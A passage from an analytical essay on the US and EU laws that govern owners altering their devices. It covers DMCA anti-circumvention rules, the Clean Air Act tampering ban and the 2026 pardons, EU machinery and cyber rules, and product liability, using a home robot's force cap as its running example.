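But neither change creates a general right to sell circumvention tools, and the repair exception doesn't cover modification. A Canadian who raised the home robot's speed cap would probably have no better defence than an American. A Canadian who rewrote a car's engine software for more power might have a worse defence, because the US exemption covers lawful modification.

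### Sellers have more to fear than owners

Section 1201 is a weak threat to someone working alone at home. The maker may never learn that one owner has changed one robot, and suing that owner would cost far more than it could recover. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. Criminal penalties apply only to people who act wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain, so they don't cover an owner who modifies a robot just to get household chores done faster.

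A seller of tools for breaking digital locks faces much more legal risk. The same range of damages applies to each tool, so a company that sold 2,000 of them could owe between $400,000 and $5 million. If it acted wilfully, its managers could face up to five years in prison for a first offence. The seller also has to advertise, which makes it easy to find. Device makers have alleged section 1201 violations over the work of independent servicers, according to TechNation, a trade magazine for medical equipment technicians.

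The tool ban can raise the cost of altering each robot by discouraging sellers. It adds the most protection to locks that take hardware to break. In the earlier example, all 5,000 interested owners would use a method that cost $10, but only 100 would use one that cost $500. If breaking the lock takes a special circuit board and no company will risk selling one, most owners face something closer to the higher price. If it takes only a file, an anonymous hobbyist can post it from another country, and the price stays near $10.

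Section 1201 gives a manufacturer no help where there is no lock, so the maker of a robot lawnmower that gives anyone administrator access can't accuse its customers of circumvention. It also doesn't apply to an owner who fits a stronger motor, covers a sensor or bolts a gun to the robot's back, since none of these involves getting past a lock on a copyrighted work. But it can apply to an owner who breaks such a lock, even if the purpose is to make the robot slower.

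## Which changes safety, emissions and product law forbid an owner to make

US federal law forbids the owner of a diesel pickup from removing its exhaust filter but not from disconnecting its airbags. Safety, emissions and product laws treat owners very unevenly. They govern the change itself, whereas copyright law governs how an owner gets past a lock.

### Two bans with different targets

The Clean Air Act's ban on tampering with emissions controls appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 7522*. It forbids "any person", including the buyer, to knowingly remove or disable an emissions control after the buyer has taken delivery of the vehicle. The ban covers any device or "element of design", so it applies to engine software as well as filters. A separate clause forbids making, selling or installing a part whose main effect is to defeat the controls, if the person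 knows or should know that it will be used that way.

The EPA's 2026 repair letters rest on an exception in the same statute for repairs that leave the control working properly.

The U.S. Code's ban on disabling vehicle safety equipment, *Making safety devices and elements inoperative*, applies only to manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses, not to private owners. These businesses may not knowingly disable equipment that a vehicle has in order to meet a federal safety standard, unless they reasonably believe that nobody will use the vehicle while the equipment is disabled, except for testing during repairs.

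The Clean Air Act once had the same gap. In 1970, Congress extended the act's ban to changes that manufacturers and dealers made after a sale. It added repair businesses and fleet operators in 1977 and everyone else in 1990. The safety ban dates from October 27, 1974, when the law that ended the seat-belt interlock took effect. Until 2012, the safety ban excluded interlocks and seat-belt buzzers, so a garage could legally disconnect one for a customer.

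The safety ban leaves owners free to disable airbags, which mainly protect people in the car, and also electronic stability control, which federal standards require and which helps keep a skidding car out of the oncoming lane. Harm to other people therefore does not seem to fully explain why the law treats safety equipment and emissions controls differently, although exhaust does drift beyond the car.

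The safety ban binds only businesses, but it can still stop many owners, because someone who wants an airbag disabled has to do it without a garage's help. The ban works best for safeguards that take skill to remove, and it covers only equipment that a federal standard requires. No federal standard requires a top-speed limiter in private cars, so the ban doesn't prevent even a dealer from removing one.

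### Inspections and traffic law

State law fills part of the gap. Traffic codes generally require a car on the road to have working brakes and lights, no matter who disabled them. Many states also ban emissions tampering, and some forbid dealers to sell a tampered vehicle, according to *EPA Tampering Policy* (Bodine, 2020). *Freedom to Fix* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that federal law doesn't override these state bans.

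Periodic inspections can enforce a rule against an owner without anyone proving who changed the car, when or why. If the car fails, the owner has to fix it or stop driving it. But many states require little or no inspection. Texas dropped its annual safety inspection for most private cars in 2025, though it kept emissions tests in its more populous counties.

California requires regular emissions checks on diesel trucks above 14,000 pounds (6.4 tonnes), including trucks from other states. In January 2026 the EPA approved those rules only for trucks registered in California (National Law Review, *Important Legal and Policy Developments Continue to Reshape Compliance*, 2026). California can still try to enforce them on other trucks under its own law, but without federal support.

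Car inspections depend on number plates and annual registration, which let the state find each car and give its owner a reason to turn up. Home robots have neither, so a yearly check of a robot's force cap would first need a register of robots.

### Why the EPA pursued sellers

According to the 2020 policy that Bodine signed as the EPA's head of enforcement, the agency generally focuses on companies that make or sell defeat devices, companies that tamper with commercial fleets, and shops that routinely remove emissions equipment. A private owner can still face a civil penalty. The U.S. Code's *Civil penalties* (2021) sets the maximum at $2,500 for anyone other than a manufacturer or dealer. Inflation adjustments had raised that to $4,819 by 2020 and $5,911 by early 2026.

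Criminal cases were rare even against businesses. The government completed 17 from 2020 to 2023, according to the National Law Review, although the EPA had estimated that emissions controls had been removed from more than half a million pickups. Those cases led to a total of 54 months in prison.

One case against a seller can affect far more trucks than one against an owner. *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics* (Guillén, 2026) lists nine people whom President Trump pardoned in July 2026. Aaron Rudolf was connected to the sale or installation of more than 250,000 defeat devices, and Matt Geouge had sold more than 14,000, continuing after the EPA warned him. Mackenzie Spurlock, by contrast, had altered at least 20 vehicles.

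None of the nine was a private owner who had altered just one vehicle. The closest was Tim Clancy, whose logistics company had tampered with at least 13 of its own trucks.

### The charges dropped in 2026

On January 21, 2026, the Justice Department told prosecutors to stop bringing criminal charges over tampering with emissions software and to drop the cases they had. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* reports that the order could affect more than a dozen pending cases and over 20 investigations.

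The department relied on an argument from the appeal of Tracy Coiteux, a repair shop owner convicted of tampering. The Clean Air Act makes it a crime to tamper with monitoring equipment that the law requires people to maintain. Coiteux's lawyers argued that the law doesn't require anyone to maintain a truck's diagnostic software, so disabling it can only be a civil offence. The EPA's career lawyers disagreed, writing in an internal memo that the law required people to maintain the software in "multiple respects". The appeals court didn't settle the question, because the government dismissed the case while the appeal was pending.

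When the president signed a memorandum on repairs on June 29, EPA administrator Lee Zeldin said the agency would not be "going after people who are fixing their own vehicle, like past administrations have", according to a transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Signs an Executive Order on Automobile Repairs* (2026). But the memorandum, the White House's *Lowering the Cost of Living by Promoting the Freedom to Fix*, tells the EPA only to "consider deprioritizing" civil action against people who try in good faith to return their own vehicles to the original configuration. An owner who removes a working filter is taking the vehicle out of that configuration. Arnold & Porter conclude that the memorandum and the EPA's guidance add little to a policy that goes back to 1974.

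Trump's July pardons covered cases involving the removal or defeat of emissions controls, mostly on other people's vehicles, although he wrote that people had faced prison for "fixing their car" (Price, 2026, *‘I AM SETTING THEM ALL FREE, RIGHT NOW!’*). He pardoned nine more people on December 3, including Tracy Coiteux, according to ABC News' *Trump grants pardons, commutations to 63 individuals* (2026). *Trump Issues More Diesel Emissions Pardons* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that he also pardoned the company of Kory Willis, another of the nine, who had said that it tuned more than 175,000 vehicles. The total is 19 people, including a Wyoming mechanic pardoned in November 2025.

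Civil penalties remain, but they may not deter a large seller. Rudolf and his company faced $7 million in civil penalties and $3 million in criminal fines, which together come to about $40 for each of the 250,000 devices. A seller could add that to the price and most customers would still pay. A seller can't pass on a prison sentence, so the January order probably matters more for tampering than the June memorandum.

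Diesel trucks may also lose the power cuts that push drivers to refill the exhaust fluid. The Environmental Defense Fund, Natural Resources Defense Council and others, which oppose the change, estimated in August that if just 2 per cent of heavy road vehicles ran without the fluid, the extra pollution by 2055 would cause between 16,200 and 37,300 premature deaths. The 2 per cent is an assumption, but the estimate shows how much harm a small minority of owners could do if both the software and the threat of prosecution became weaker.

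### What a ban does when nobody prosecutes owners

A private owner who disables a pickup's emissions controls has little reason to fear EPA enforcement. The separate ban on selling defeat devices would remain even if Congress allowed owners to disable the controls. The ban on tampering by owners still has some indirect effects.

The ban makes an altered truck harder to keep running. Under the 2020 policy, a shop that receives a truck with a tampered exhaust system is generally safe from enforcement if it restores the system or declines the job, so a careful shop has a reason not to service the system as altered. The owner also loses the exemption from section 1201, because that exemption covers only lawful modifications. The ban also gives states a federal rule to build on when they inspect vehicles.

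All of these effects come from people such as a mechanic, an inspector or a dealer who won't take the truck in part exchange, rather than from a federal prosecutor. If a state has no inspections and the owner does the repairs at home, the ban constrains the owner very little. This is consistent with the large differences between states in the EPA's tampering estimates, though other factors, such as how many people drive diesel pickups for work, could also explain them.

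Neither federal ban covers the home robot, which has no engine and isn't a motor vehicle. The US Consumer Product Safety Act regulates what companies make and sell, and doesn't forbid buyers to alter their own goods. An American owner who raised the force cap from 100 newtons to 900 might violate section 1201 by breaking the lock. If the maker had left the cap unlocked, no federal product safety law would forbid the change.

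### European rules for makers

The EU puts more duties on makers. Its main rules on altered machines are the Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023), the Cyber Resilience Act, and the new Product Liability Directive. For cars, it also applies two United Nations regulations, No. 155 on cybersecurity and No. 156 on software updates.

| Rule | Start date for new products | Does it require a lock against the owner? | Does it require a record of changes? |
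|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | January 20, 2027 | Arguably, for safety software | Yes |
| Cyber Resilience Act | December 11, 2027 | No | Yes, but users can opt out |
| UN Regulations 155 and 156, in the EU | July 2022 for new models, July 2024 for all new vehicles | In part | Partly: the car must report its approved software version |
| Product Liability Directive | After December 9, 2026 | No | No |

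The Machinery Regulation comes closest to requiring a lock on the force cap. Makers must identify the software and data on which a machine's safety depends and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. The regulation makes no exception for corruption by the owner, but its rule on control systems mentions foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties, which suggests that its drafters were thinking mainly of outsiders. The word "adequately" is also open to interpretation. A maker could say that a password is enough for a cap on a weak arm, while a stronger arm needs secure boot.

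The duty to keep evidence is clearer. The machine must record any "legitimate or illegitimate intervention" in its safety software, so the maker can't leave out changes the owner was entitled to make. The machine must also keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. This log is meant to help authorities check compliance, and the regulation doesn't give a second-hand buyer a right to see it. But the machine must always be able to show which safety software is installed, in an easily accessible form, and a buyer could use that to spot an unapproved version.

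A home robot might be exempt from all of these rules. The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they come under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, and a robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment. The maker could argue that a robot that washes dishes is a household appliance. It would have a weaker case if it sold the same robot to a hotel.

### When a modifier becomes the manufacturer

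Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. They have to assess the risks, prepare the technical documents, declare that the machine complies and put the CE mark on it. A change is substantial if it meets three conditions:

- The manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
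- It makes new protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Suppose a hotel raises its robot's force cap to 900 newtons, which the maker didn't plan for and which increases the risk to guests. If the arm now needs sensors that stop it when somebody comes near, and these have to work with the safety controller, the change is substantial and the hotel becomes the manufacturer. Lowering the cap to 60 newtons normally wouldn't increase the risk, so the hotel could do that without any paperwork.

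Private owners are exempt, because "non-professional users" who modify a machine for their own use don't count as manufacturers. Euronorm's guide for machine builders, *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, quotes this clause and calls the exemption strange. A household could therefore make the same change as the hotel without certifying anything. A repair shop paid to make the change would have to take on the manufacturer's duties, which few shops could afford for one robot. The American rule on airbags has a similar effect, since owners are free to make the change themselves but can't easily hire someone to do it.

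### Changes the user has authorised

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software and a data connection, but not cars, which have their own rules. It requires makers to protect programs, commands and settings against changes "not authorised by the user". A user who raises the force cap has authorised that change, so a maker that allows it has not broken this rule. The act doesn't forbid makers to lock owners out. A maker that claims this clause requires a lockout is wrong, although it could still cite the Machinery Regulation.

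The act also requires products to record security-relevant activity, including changes to data and functions, but lets the user opt out. A robot covered by both laws would need two logs, or one log in two parts, so that the owner could switch off the record of who logged in and when, but not the record of changes to the force cap.

Cars have stricter rules. Regulation 156 requires carmakers to protect the authenticity of updates and to prevent unauthorised changes to the version numbers that identify approved software. An inspector must be able to read those numbers through a standard connection. Regulation 155 requires makers to consider a long list of threats, including someone falsifying a car's mileage. The seller usually gains from that, so the rules treat a legitimate owner as a possible attacker.

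Both regulations set conditions for approving new models, while penalties for owners come from national law. In Germany, for instance, a car loses its permission to operate if someone changes it in a way that is likely to endanger other road users or that worsens its exhaust emissions or noise. The owner may keep the altered car in a garage but can't legally drive it on the road.

### Who pays when an altered machine hurts someone

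Makers say they need locks partly because a court may hold them liable for what an owner did. In the US, that liability varies by state. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastics moulding machine, and a worker's hand was crushed. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer wasn't responsible for a danger the employer had created by altering a safe machine.

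Eighteen years later, in *Liriano v. Hobart*, the same court considered the case of a teenager injured by a meat grinder after his employer removed its guard. It held that a manufacturer may have to warn people about the danger of using a machine without its guard, even if it isn't liable for the design. In New York, the home robot's maker would have a good defence if a robot that was safe when sold broke a guest's wrist after the owner raised the cap. The maker would still be wise to put a warning on the arm, because the guest won't have seen the manual.

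The EU's Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products, even without proof of carelessness, and counts software as a product. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially is treated as its manufacturer. A dealer who changed robots' force cap to 900 newtons and sold them would be liable for their defects, except those in parts the change didn't affect. A household that alters its own robot and keeps it isn't treated as a manufacturer, so an injured guest would have to sue the owner under ordinary national law, which usually requires proving that the owner was at fault.

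The maker could still be liable in that case. A court judges whether a product is defective partly by how people can be expected to use it, and the directive's preamble includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. If the maker put the force cap in an open menu with no warning, the guest could argue that the robot was defective from the start. If that argument succeeded, the maker would owe the guest full compensation even though the owner had also contributed to the injury, and would then have to recover a share from the owner. The directive therefore gives makers a financial reason to lock the cap, or at least to make it hard to change by accident, though it doesn't require a lock.

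The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who posts a new walking program for the robot would not be liable under it, but a company that built the same program into a robot it sold would be.
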